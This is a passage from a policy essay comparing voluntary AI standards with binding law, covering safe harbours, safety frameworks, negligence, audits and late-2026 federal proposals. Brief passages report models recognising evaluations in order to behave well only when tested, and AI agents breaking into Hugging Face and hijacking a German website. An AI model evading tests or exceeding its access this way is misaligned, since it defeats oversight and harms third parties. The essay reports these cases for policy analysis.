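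In practice, signing the code simplifies a company's dealings with the regulator. The Commission concentrates on whether the company keeps the code's commitments, and can take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to meet all the duties in the Act that apply to their models.

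The Commission gained the power to fine these providers in August 2026. A signatory that breaks a commitment in the code loses its easiest way to show that it complied with the law, but the breach is not automatically illegal.

### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

A safe harbour protects companies from some or all liability if they follow a recognised standard. Texas has one in force. Colorado passed one in 2024 but later replaced the law that contained it.

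| | Texas, from January 2026 | Colorado's 2024 act | Colorado's new law, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents named | The latest NIST profile for generative AI, or another recognised framework | The latest NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent | None |
| What the company must show | It found the violation through internal review, and substantially complies with the framework | It found and fixed the violation, and otherwise complies with the framework | It fixed the violation within 60 days of a notice |
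| What it gains | A court cannot find it liable to the state | A defence against the attorney general | It usually avoids penalties |

Fryc's survey of US state laws, *Incentives or Obligations?*, describes the Texas provision as a defence for companies that comply with NIST's framework. The text in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) is narrower, because the company must also have discovered the violation itself through an internal review. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon reads it the same way in *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*.

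The same provision also protects companies that do not use NIST's profile. A company can escape liability if it discovers the violation through its own tests, by following a state agency's guidelines, or from feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred. The profile matters only for violations found through internal review. The incentive to adopt it is therefore weaker than a summary of the law suggests, though the law rewards companies for looking for their own mistakes.

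Colorado's 2024 act required more of companies that used high-risk AI systems. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Amended* (2024), a late version of the bill, required them to run a risk management programme as "an iterative process" and update it regularly. The programme also had to be reasonable in light of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or something equivalent. This was close to making continual improvement a legal duty. The safe harbour protected companies only if they both found and corrected the violation, and they had to prove that they qualified.

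The act was due to apply from 30 June 2026. After a federal lawsuit, the attorney general confirmed he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* (2026). Governor Jared Polis had already signed a replacement on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the replacement takes effect in January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. Companies therefore probably never had a chance to use the 2024 act's defence.

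The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mentions neither NIST nor ISO. It requires companies to tell people when an automated system influences an important decision about them, such as a loan or a job, and, where commercially reasonable, to offer human review after a bad outcome. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) argues that losing the defence matters less than it seems, because companies need it less when their duties are clearer. This makes sense for a company worried about penalties, but the law firm also expects compliance teams to debate whether to keep procedures that are now optional, and some teams will presumably drop them.

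Other states have adopted or proposed different uses for the same documents. Fryc reports that Montana requires companies that use AI in critical infrastructure to consider outside standards when they manage risk. A Washington bill would presume that companies following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 comply with its rules. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would go further by protecting companies from product liability lawsuits, and this protection would affect injured people as well as the state. To qualify, a developer would have to test its system in line with industry best practice and send the attorney general information about the system's training data, its risks and the results of attacks by testers.

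### Duties to publish a safety framework

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes a company's own promises enforceable without naming any standard. *California § 22757.12* (2025) requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to incorporating national and international standards and industry best practice.

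A developer could probably satisfy that last requirement by explaining that it uses only part of ISO/IEC 42001. But it is legally bound to follow any rule it publishes. If it commits in its framework to two weeks of tests for hacking ability but releases a model after three days, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

The developer can still change the rule. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires it to review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore shorten the tests to three days on 1 March, release a model on 5 March, and give its reasons on 31 March. The law sets no standard for how convincing the justification has to be.

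The EU's Code of Practice is stricter about timing. Signatories with the most capable models must assess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months. Each update needs a version number and a change log that explains what changed and why. The company must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, access to the updated framework within five business days of confirming it. The public may see only a summary. In the example, the regulator would learn of the shorter tests within about a week of the company approving them, and the public might learn later.

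These duties make it harder for companies to abandon a promise unnoticed, but they also give companies a reason to promise less. A promise of "at least 14 days of testing" is easier to break and to check than a promise of "appropriate testing". A yearly review requires a company to reread its framework but not to change it.

### Standards as evidence of reasonable care

A standard can matter in a lawsuit even if no statute mentions it. Someone who sues a company for negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A published standard helps a jury decide what reasonable care would have involved.

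Fryc cites *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five*, a South Carolina case about a child injured on a school playground. The trial judge did not let the jury hear about voluntary guidelines for playground equipment. The appeals court disagreed, saying industry standards are often "highly probative", meaning useful as proof. In a 2012 case against a cruise line, a federal court in Florida said advisory guidelines were admissible but "not conclusive".

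A company can be held liable even if it follows its industry's usual practice. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Most tug owners at the time didn't supply them, but the court still held the owners responsible. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry might be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution, so courts must ultimately decide what is required.

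Many courts also admit standards as evidence in product liability cases, where the question is usually whether the product was defective, but a minority of states exclude them. Following a standard can protect a company from punitive damages, which are meant to punish especially bad conduct. But Fryc lists exceptions, including when a company met industry standards but knew about a remaining danger and neither fixed it nor warned anyone.

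Fryc says courts already use texts like NIST's framework to define the standard of care, but none of the decisions he cites on how much weight a standard carries applies an AI standard. They concern things such as playgrounds, a cruise line, cars and tyres. His claim is better read as a prediction, and it is a reasonable one because nothing in those decisions depends on the technology.

### A fitness coach after an accident

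Suppose a developer sells a chatbot that plans people's diets and exercise. An update adds a "tough" setting, which tells users to keep fasting even after they say they feel faint. A customer in Texas follows the advice, collapses, and suffers permanent injuries. A week later, the developer's monthly internal review finds the problem, and staff remove the setting.

Texas prohibits AI that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" physical self-harm. The attorney general would have to prove that the developer intended this, which would be difficult if the developer had made a mistake. If he argued that the developer deliberately designed a setting to make users ignore warning signs, he would have to notify the developer and give it 60 days to cure the violation, document the fix and change its internal policies.

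If the developer can't cure the violation because of the injury, a court could impose a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000. Since the developer found the problem through an internal review, it could invoke the safe harbour, but it would need to show that it substantially complied with the latest NIST profile for generative AI or a similar framework. If it succeeds, the court can't find it liable to the state.

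The injured customer can still sue for negligence, because the safe harbour covers only actions brought by the state. The developer can show the jury its risk assessment, its test results and the records of its monthly reviews. The customer's lawyer can reply that the developer could easily have stopped the advice whenever a user reported feeling faint.

Judge Hand later expressed this kind of argument as a formula. A precaution is reasonable, and leaving it out is negligent, if

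*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the harm. If 100,000 people use the setting and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of serious injury in a year, the developer should expect two injuries. At $500,000 each, the expected harm is $1 million. If a filter that prevents nearly all of them costs $50,000, leaving it out looks negligent, even if NIST's profile doesn't mention fasting. Courts rarely have such precise numbers, but they often reason in this way.

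The developer could therefore defeat the state and lose to the customer. Its chances in both cases depend on how it used the voluntary document:

| What the developer did | Action by Texas | Lawsuit by the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the profile and removed the setting as soon as its review found the danger | The safe harbour applies | Its records are good evidence of care, but it can still lose |
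| Followed the profile on paper and left a warning about the setting unanswered for months | The safe harbour is doubtful, since it may not have substantially complied | Its own records count against it and may support punitive damages |
| Used no framework | It cannot rely on its internal review, though feedback or testing might give it a defence | The customer can cite the profile as evidence of what a careful company would have done |

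A developer that used a framework may be worse off in a lawsuit than one that used none if it documented a danger and did nothing about it. This gives companies a strong reason to act on the dangers they find, but it also gives less careful companies a reason not to look for them.

### Broken promises and deception law

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Commission considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A company could therefore face a case if it advertises an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate it doesn't have, but it doesn't break this rule by ignoring the standard if it never mentions it.

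The FTC has used this power to enforce voluntary schemes before. Two of them, Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, let American companies receive personal data from Europe if they promised to protect it. The FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part.

Promises in a safety framework are harder for the FTC to enforce. Suppose a developer says it will test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons, then skips the test. The statement was false, but the FTC would also have to show that it mattered to customers, and someone who bought a chatbot to write e-mails may never have read it. The FTC could show this more easily for a business that chose the developer for its safety record. If the developer had said only "we aim to test", the statement might not be false even though it skipped the test.

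A company can usually avoid legal trouble by changing a promise before breaking it. But in 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' personal information, then changed its policy and applied the new version to information it had already collected. An AI developer that weakened its safeguards for customers with existing contracts might face a similar argument.

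The penalties are also modest at first. The FTC usually starts by getting an order that requires the company to stop, and it can seek large fines if the company breaks that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order. SB 53 closes part of this gap in California by directly prohibiting large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks. The state doesn't need to show that a customer relied on the statement.

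### Laws that require an audit

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires more than publication. Illinois became the third state with a safety law for large AI developers and the first to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The rest of the act closely follows the laws in California and New York (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

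The audit duty applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. It takes effect in January 2028, a year after most of the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These amounts are small for companies of this size, so an embarrassing audit report may worry them more.

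Developers must publish a redacted version of the report. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks* describes the audits as checking compliance with the law, while a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, describes them as checking compliance with the developer's own framework. The two largely overlap, because the law requires a developer to implement the framework it writes. If a developer states in its framework that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor will presumably have to check that.

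Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. But as under the White House Accord, a developer that promises little could pass more easily than a competitor that promises more. Customers and journalists would need to read each developer's framework alongside its audit report to notice the difference.

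Two California bills from the 2025–26 legislative session address who should assess AI safety and what legal effect a good assessment should have. Under an early version of SB 813, the attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury or property damage, the developer could use the certificate as a defence, a form of safe harbour. The private organisations could update their requirements much faster than a legislature. But they would compete for developers' business, and a developer would have good reason to choose the most lenient one. The attorney general could withdraw the designation of an organisation that did its job badly, but this might come too late if nobody noticed the problem before an accident.

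AB 1405 deals with AI auditors rather than liability. Under the bill, auditors would enrol with a state agency and follow rules on conflicts of interest. The bill wouldn't specify what auditors should look for, but members of the public could report them for misconduct, including overlooking problems.

### Dated and undated references

A legislature that refers to a standard has to decide which version it means. If it names a dated edition, the requirement is clear, but the reference stays the same when the standard improves. Suppose a law gives a defence to companies that follow a 2026 standard, and in 2028 the standards committee adds a test for agents that hide their mistakes. A company that skips the new test keeps its defence, while one that switches to the 2028 edition may put its defence at risk if the committee removed something the old edition required.

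US federal agencies routinely incorporate private standards into regulations. The reference covers only the edition the agency approved, so the agency has to amend the regulation to adopt a newer one. Similarly, in the EU, a revised standard gives companies a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has checked and cited the new edition.

Texas chose an undated reference to the "most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile, so the law follows NIST's revisions automatically, but Texas has no control over them. The White House has already ordered NIST to remove several subjects from its main framework. If the White House does the same with the generative AI profile, what companies in Texas need to do to qualify for the defence will change without a vote in the Texas legislature.

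An undated reference to ISO/IEC 42001 lets a private committee, which can include employees of the regulated companies, change the law's effect by revising the standard. Courts in some US states have struck down laws that adopt a private body's future standards, because only the legislature can make law. A safe harbour is less open to this objection than a binding rule, since nobody has to use it. However, if the protection is valuable enough, most companies will follow the committee's text anyway.

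Undated references can also put companies out of compliance when a standard is updated. If NIST published a new profile on a Monday and an accident happened that Friday, a Texas company that had carefully followed the old one would no longer comply with the "most recent version". A court would probably be lenient, because the law requires only substantial compliance, but the text has no transition period.

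Legislatures can avoid most of these problems in a few ways:

- **Name a dated edition and let a regulator update it.** The regulator can review each new edition before adopting it. This works only if the regulator has the staff to do so promptly.
- **Accept the previous edition for a limited time.** For example, a company could rely on the old text for six months after a new one appears.
- **Make the reference expire.** If a dated reference lapses after two years, the legislature or regulator has to look at it again.
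- **Let an official choose among standards.** Colorado's 2024 act allowed the attorney general to designate other frameworks, and a New York bill would do the same.

The first option probably suits AI best because it keeps a public official responsible for the content without requiring a new statute for every revision. The regulator could also refuse an edition that weakened an important requirement.

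### When the minimum becomes the ceiling

A safe harbour encourages companies to meet the standard, but it can also remove their reason to go further. Suppose a developer already follows the standard and still expects to pay $3 million a year in damages under ordinary negligence law. An extra precaution that halves the harm would save the developer $1.5 million a year in damages, which is more than the $1 million a year it costs.

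If the safe harbour protects the developer from all these claims, the precaution saves it nothing. The developer keeps its $1 million, and the victims bear the extra $1.5 million of harm. Partial protection can have the same effect. If the developer remains liable for a share *s* of the damages, the precaution pays only when

1.5*s* > 1, or *s* > 2/3

A safe harbour that removed even 40% of the developer's liability would therefore be enough to make this precaution unprofitable.

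Supporters can reply that many companies fall far short of the standard. If legal protection persuades a hundred careless companies to start testing their systems, that may prevent more harm than extra precautions at a few leading companies would have. This argument works well for ordinary business software, where many companies do similar things and the standard covers most of the important risks. It is much weaker for frontier developers, because there are few of them and they are likely to discover new dangers before any committee has written about them.

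Legislators can limit the damage by protecting companies only from state penalties, as Texas does, so that victims can still sue. They can also deny protection for dangers that a company knew about and failed to address. Colorado's 2024 condition that a company must have found and fixed the problem was a good idea because it rewarded corrective action instead of paperwork. The EU's presumption leaves authorities free to act against a dangerous system, so providers still have some reason to do more than the standard requires.

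A standard can be too low from the start. If companies know that a committee's standard will determine their liability, they have more reason to join the committee and argue for weaker requirements. They have less to gain from this if a regulator can reject the standard.

### Paying to read the law

Once a standard has legal effect, people may have to pay to find out what is legally expected of them. A copy of ISO/IEC 42001, for example, costs about 200 Swiss francs.

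In the EU, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused because the standards were under copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for the organisations, holding that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest in reading them outweighed the reasons for withholding them. The case concerned only the requested documents, and the judgment did not order standards bodies to publish all their standards for free. ISO and IEC later sued the Commission over the release of standards based on their texts.

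In 2023 a US federal appeals court similarly allowed Public.Resource.Org to post standards that governments had incorporated into law, because copying them for non-commercial purposes was fair use. It is less clear whether this reasoning covers a standard that a statute mentions only in a safe harbour, since companies can obey the law without reading the standard.

Standards bodies say that selling standards pays for the staff who run committees and manage votes. Without that income, they might have to charge participants more, which would make it even harder for small organisations to help with drafting. Critics answer that these bodies don't pay most of the experts who write the standards, and that citizens should be able to read any text that affects their rights.

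Governments could pay for a licence that lets anyone read the standards they use in law, or refer only to free documents. Some standards bodies already offer free online copies that users can't download or print. These are enough for checking a clause, but inconvenient for a company that has to work with the text. The price of a standard hardly matters to a developer that can afford an audit, but it matters more to the fitness coach's injured customer, who may have to buy the standard to learn whether the developer followed it.

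## The arguments for standards and for binding law

A law that refers to a standard combines the two, but legislators still have to decide what to make compulsory. Nearly everyone in the debate wants both standards and statutes, and they mostly disagree about which to rely on more, and when.

### The "second-best" case for standards

Mueller and Yoo don't claim that private standards are ideal. An ideal system would be expert, quick, democratic and cheap to enforce, and they argue that no system can manage all of this. Citing the economist Harold Demsetz, they warn against the "nirvana fallacy" of rejecting an option because it falls short of an ideal that nobody could build. They compare standards with conventional regulation instead, and prefer standards on four grounds:

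| Advantage they claim | Weakness they concede | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experimentation: companies can try rival approaches and keep the best | Companies may ignore standards that bring no sales, such as those against biased algorithms, or choose lenient ones | Companies fear regulation, lawsuits and a public backlash |
| Expertise: AI engineers know the technology best, and agencies can't match salaries of up to $800,000 for new PhDs | Large companies can steer a text towards their own interests | Companies' interests often conflict, and standards bodies can adopt fairer procedures |
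| Adaptability: standards bodies see changes coming and can respond quickly | Committees may standardise too early, or exclude people to save time | Standards bodies can weigh speed against quality and legitimacy |
| Reach: companies in many countries can follow the same text | Governments try to influence it | Standards bodies can give governments a formal advisory role |

Their example of useful experimentation is wireless networking. Many people expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. A government that had mandated Bluetooth early would have picked the worse option. The US government made a similar mistake in the 1990s when it promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that gave law enforcement a way to read messages. Few people used it, partly because a researcher found serious flaws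 in it.

But people who bought a slow wireless device noticed straight away, and they were the ones affected. A developer that chooses a weak safety test may never learn that it is weak, and the dangers it misses may harm other people. Competition between safety standards will therefore tend to favour the ones companies like, which may not be those that protect the public.

Mueller and Yoo mostly compare standards with detailed commands about how to build a product. Their worry that such commands freeze a technology applies much less to California's law, which requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety rules. Even product approval can leave room for change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices agree with the agency in advance on a range of later changes, and reviews a device again only if a change falls outside that range.

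To limit industry influence, Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants. If charities and consumer groups make up 15% of a committee and most of them object to a clause, the other 85% can hear them out and still declare a consensus. The stricter rule would let the objectors block the clause. This would be a real protection, but Mueller and Yoo admit that ISO and IEC, which began the earliest large programme of AI standards, fall well short on access and transparency. They are therefore comparing improved standards bodies with existing regulators, which is close to the mistake Demsetz described.

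Supporters of non-binding standards have good evidence that the details of laws go out of date. The EU drafted its AI Act for systems with a single purpose and had to rework the text after ChatGPT appeared. The Act also presumes that a model is especially risky if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 set its threshold at 10²⁶. Within months of the veto, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched leading Western ones with much less computing power.

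Standards bodies can misjudge a technology too. In the 1980s ISO, backed by many governments, planned a complete set of network standards in advance, and engineers found them too complicated. The simpler internet protocols won because their designers tested working versions first. But as Mueller and Yoo acknowledge, waiting to see what works exposes the public to harm when AI systems are dangerous.

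Non-binding standards rely heavily on the threat of regulation to keep companies compliant, but that threat can fade, as it did for a time in Australia.

The best reason to prefer standards is that nobody yet knows which precautions work. If a standard recommends a bad test, some companies will ignore it and may find a better one, whereas a law that requires the test makes every company use it until legislators or regulators change the rule.

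### The case for binding law

The argument for binding law usually starts with competition. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes a prisoner's dilemma among developers, like the one in the five-firm model. He thinks it may need a remedy like labour law, which stops employers from competing by treating workers worse.

A law solves the dilemma only if developers expect breaking it to cost them more than they would gain. Suppose a developer can earn an extra $50 million by skipping a month of tests. If the maximum fine is $1 million, as it is in California, the fine alone won't stop the developer, even if the state catches it every time. With a $200 million fine, a one-in-four chance of getting caught would cancel the gain on average.

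Wildeford also points out that companies can withdraw a pledge at any time. In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped this commitment in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Wildeford concedes that the change may have been justified. Governments also reverse their decisions. President Trump revoked federal AI safety requirements by executive order in January 2025, and Colorado repealed its AI act before it took effect. But a legislature has to repeal a statute in public, and voters can punish its members for it.

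Outsiders have even less say over what companies promise in the first place. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six ways of governing AI on six questions from political theory. These are his ratings for three of them:

| Question | Developers' voluntary commitments | EU AI Act | FDA rules for AI medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the people affected accept the reasons for decisions? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
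| Does anyone have to explain their conduct and face consequences? | Failing | Strained | Strong |
| Can outsiders correct or stop a system? | Strained | Adequate | Strong |
| Can the people affected challenge decisions? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Are decisions made at the lowest level that works? | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Does the arrangement keep working if one part fails? | Failing | Adequate | Strained |

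Rost did the ratings alone, using his own framework, and offers the patterns as hypotheses for others to test. He also acknowledges that the voluntary commitments cover the most capable models. The commitments may score badly because they are voluntary, because such models are hard to oversee, or both. The FDA's high scores come mostly from narrower systems that its reviewers can still understand.

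Some of Rost's ratings are debatable. He rates developers' commitments "strained" on whether outsiders can stop a system because companies can correct themselves, but the question is about outsiders. He rates the UK AI Security Institute "failing" on the same question because it can't compel anyone. He accepts that a reviewer could reasonably rate both "failing". His statement that developers' commitments have no outside verification is also less accurate now that METR works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, though neither company has to keep letting it in.

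The EU's scores show that passing a law isn't enough. By early 2025, only three of the 27 member states had named both of the national authorities that the AI Act requires. Making a flawed test legally binding also doesn't fix it. Rost cites research in which models recognised evaluations with up to 80% accuracy. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test can mislead a government inspector as easily as a company's own staff.

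Inconsistency between companies is another argument for law. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid*, gives the example of model cards, documents in which developers describe how they trained and tested a model. Meta disclosed the training data for its first Llama model but not for the second. Several companies also had policies against election misinformation, yet their image generators produced fake election pictures when a campaign group tested them in March 2024.

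These two examples support different conclusions about the need for binding law. Midjourney, the worst performer in the group's tests, blocked fake images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump a few days after the report, without any new law. Anyone could repeat those tests, so bad publicity was enough. But nobody outside Meta could work out exactly what it had trained its second model on, and publicity can do much less about a breach that outsiders can't see.

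Even an honest developer that keeps every promise has decided for itself how much danger to impose on people who never agreed to the risk and can't vote the company out. This is the best reason for binding law, and better standards would not remove the problem unless the people at risk had real power over what the standards require.

### Standards first, law later

Wildeford argues that governments should let companies try safety practices voluntarily and then turn the ones that work into law. First one company writes a policy, then several make joint commitments, and successful practices spread through the industry. If too few companies follow them, the government makes them compulsory. This gives legislators evidence before they act, and might keep them from passing something like the US environmental review law, under which a full review can take over four years and delay the clean energy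 projects the law should help.

Gupta describes the same sequence in social media. Platforms voluntarily set up procedures for users' complaints, and India and the EU later required them. Wildeford's main example is aviation, where he says airlines' voluntary practices became the basis for federal rules. But Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, when regular passenger services in the United States had barely begun. Aviation companies had asked for the law because they thought people wouldn't fly without federal safety rules.

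AI safety frameworks have already gone from voluntary standard to binding law. Anthropic introduced its first framework in 2023, and a California law of 2025 made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. But the law covers the part that companies found easiest to accept. It does not require them to pause training when safeguards are missing, and Anthropic has since dropped its own unconditional promise to do so.

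Legislators who wait to see what works in industry will learn which practices companies can afford, and these are not necessarily the ones that prevent the most harm. An expensive precaution may never spread widely enough to look like good practice, so a law that copies the industry will leave it out. Legislators can avoid this by asking separately which precautions would be worth requiring even if no company has adopted them.

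Wildeford also doubts that there is enough time. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapse killed 78 people in 1911, but an AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to apply the lesson. He concludes that voluntary commitments are a good start but governments may need to step in earlier than usual.

Marchant and Gutierrez, who counted the 634 soft-law programmes, see soft law as a complement to legislation. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation*, which draws on Marchant's work, suggests using legislation for products such as self-driving cars, where failures can kill people and development takes years, and soft law for software that changes too quickly for legislation, such as tools against disinformation. For such software, a law can set a general requirement such as transparency and leave the details to experts.

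This works for most uses of AI, but frontier models are a harder case because their failures could kill people and the technology changes within months. For these models, the better part of the proposal is to separate the duty from the details of how to meet it.

### Who wanted what in late 2026

The companies' position has changed twice. In spring 2025, Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) reported that leading developers had stopped asking for regulation and warning of dangers, and were talking about growth and beating China. On 9 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do.

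OpenAI wants testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists required evaluations before a model's release. The company also backed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support. Governor Newsom signed two of them the same day, SB 813 on independent evaluation and AB 1405 on AI auditors. OpenAI now also supports the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

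Critics close to the White House say the companies want rules that would protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors, NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports. It is reasonable to suspect this of any company that asks for regulation. But OpenAI proposes that the rules cover only the handful of companies with the most powerful models and not restrict open models, so small competitors would avoid most of the cost unless Congress widened the scope.

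The Trump administration prefers voluntary measures. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for developers to give the government access to some models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and explicitly rules out using this framework for mandatory licensing. The White House Accord followed in September. OpenAI signed it less than three weeks after saying that voluntary commitments were not enough. These positions are consistent if the company sees the accord as a stopgap.

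Members of Congress from both parties have proposed binding rules:

| Proposal | What it would do | Open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft, September | Impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models | It would override state AI laws |
| FRONTIER Act | Set federal rules for oversight of frontier developers | As introduced, it bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. One sponsor now wants to keep stricter state laws |
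| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Require incident reports within 15 days and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | It covers only systems that companies offer to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing |
| American AI Security Act, November | Give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 if extended, to review a model before release | The developer can release the model if the government misses the deadline |

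Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes the Senate draft. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Two members of Congress introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The act might not have applied to that breach because it began during a structured test of an unreleased model.

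By mid-September, 11 AI bills had left committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November the Democrats won majorities in both houses. More than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Crowell & Moring (2026, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*) expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety rules but considers their scope and timing uncertain because Trump is still president. In late November the main federal proposals were still not law, but states continued to add legal duties (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*).

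### Choosing by the features of the problem

The arguments on both sides depend on assumptions that hold for some requirements and not for others. Four features of a problem matter most:

| Feature | A voluntary standard is the better choice when | Binding law is the better choice when |
|---|---|---|
| How fast good practice changes | It changes every few months | It stays much the same for years |
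| Severity of the harm | The harm is limited and people can repair it | The harm is catastrophic or permanent |
| Visibility of breaches | Customers or journalists can spot them | Only someone with legal powers could find them |
| Who bears the loss | The company or its customers | Strangers |

The features can conflict. If a harm is catastrophic but nobody knows how to prevent it, a strict law may require something useless, while the worst companies may ignore a voluntary standard. Splitting the requirement into parts then helps identify which part needs legal force.

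Good practice in testing AI models changes quickly, so a test method fixed in law would soon be out of date. Suppose a law gets 95% of companies to use an outdated test that catches only 60% of dangerous flaws. A voluntary standard is kept current, so its test catches 90%, but only 70% of companies use it. If flaws are equally common at every company, testing under the law would find 57% of them (0.95 × 0.6) and testing under the standard would find 63% (0.7 × 0.9).

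But companies that skip a voluntary test may well be the careless ones. If they have twice as many flaws each as companies that test, the standard catches only 48% of flaws and the law catches 54%. The best arrangement is therefore a legal duty to test, with the test methods set out in a standard that experts can revise quickly. Someone independent also has to check that the chosen method is good enough, or a company could satisfy the law with an easy test.

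**Incident reporting.** The basic duty to tell the authorities about a serious incident needs little revision, although the definition of an incident may change. Breaches of this duty are hard to detect, because outsiders often don't know that an incident happened. The Business Times reports that OpenAI's agents took over a German website in the spring and used it as a message board for other agents, and that company officials knew for weeks before the public did. The website's owner, not OpenAI, bore much of the harm. These points favour requiring incident reporting by law.

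The main objection to mandatory reporting is that companies may look less carefully for problems. US aviation deals with this by requiring operators to report accidents but offering a voluntary, confidential programme for near-misses. NASA has run the programme since 1976, and regulators usually waive penalties for people who use it to report an unintentional violation. AI could have a similar arrangement, with a legal deadline for reporting serious incidents and protection for companies that share near-misses.

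The case for binding law is strongest for requiring developers to halt training when safeguards are missing. A developer that stops loses money and perhaps its lead, while other people may suffer permanent harm if it continues. Outsiders usually can't see a training run, and a single company that refuses to stop could cause a disaster. If six developers each had a 90% chance of keeping a pledge to stop, and decided independently, the chance that all six would keep it would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If legal penalties raised each developer's chance to 99%, the chance for all six would rise to about 94%.

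But legislators would have to say when safeguards count as missing, and Anthropic has already found that it could not settle such a question with its tests for biological risks. An unclear result is a good reason to stop training for a limited period and investigate, because a mistaken halt loses a company time and money, while the damage from a dangerous run may be permanent. Experts could keep the list of required safeguards and tests in a standard, and a regulator could have the power to order the halt.

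The most serious objection to a mandatory halt is that a national law can't stop developers abroad. Standards cross borders more easily, but a foreign company that wants to take the lead has little reason to follow a voluntary standard that would require it to stop. Governments would need an agreement and some way to check that the others were complying. Even within the United States, the proposed bills don't clearly let the government halt the training of an unreleased model, because the American AI Security Act applies just before release and the AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that are already available.
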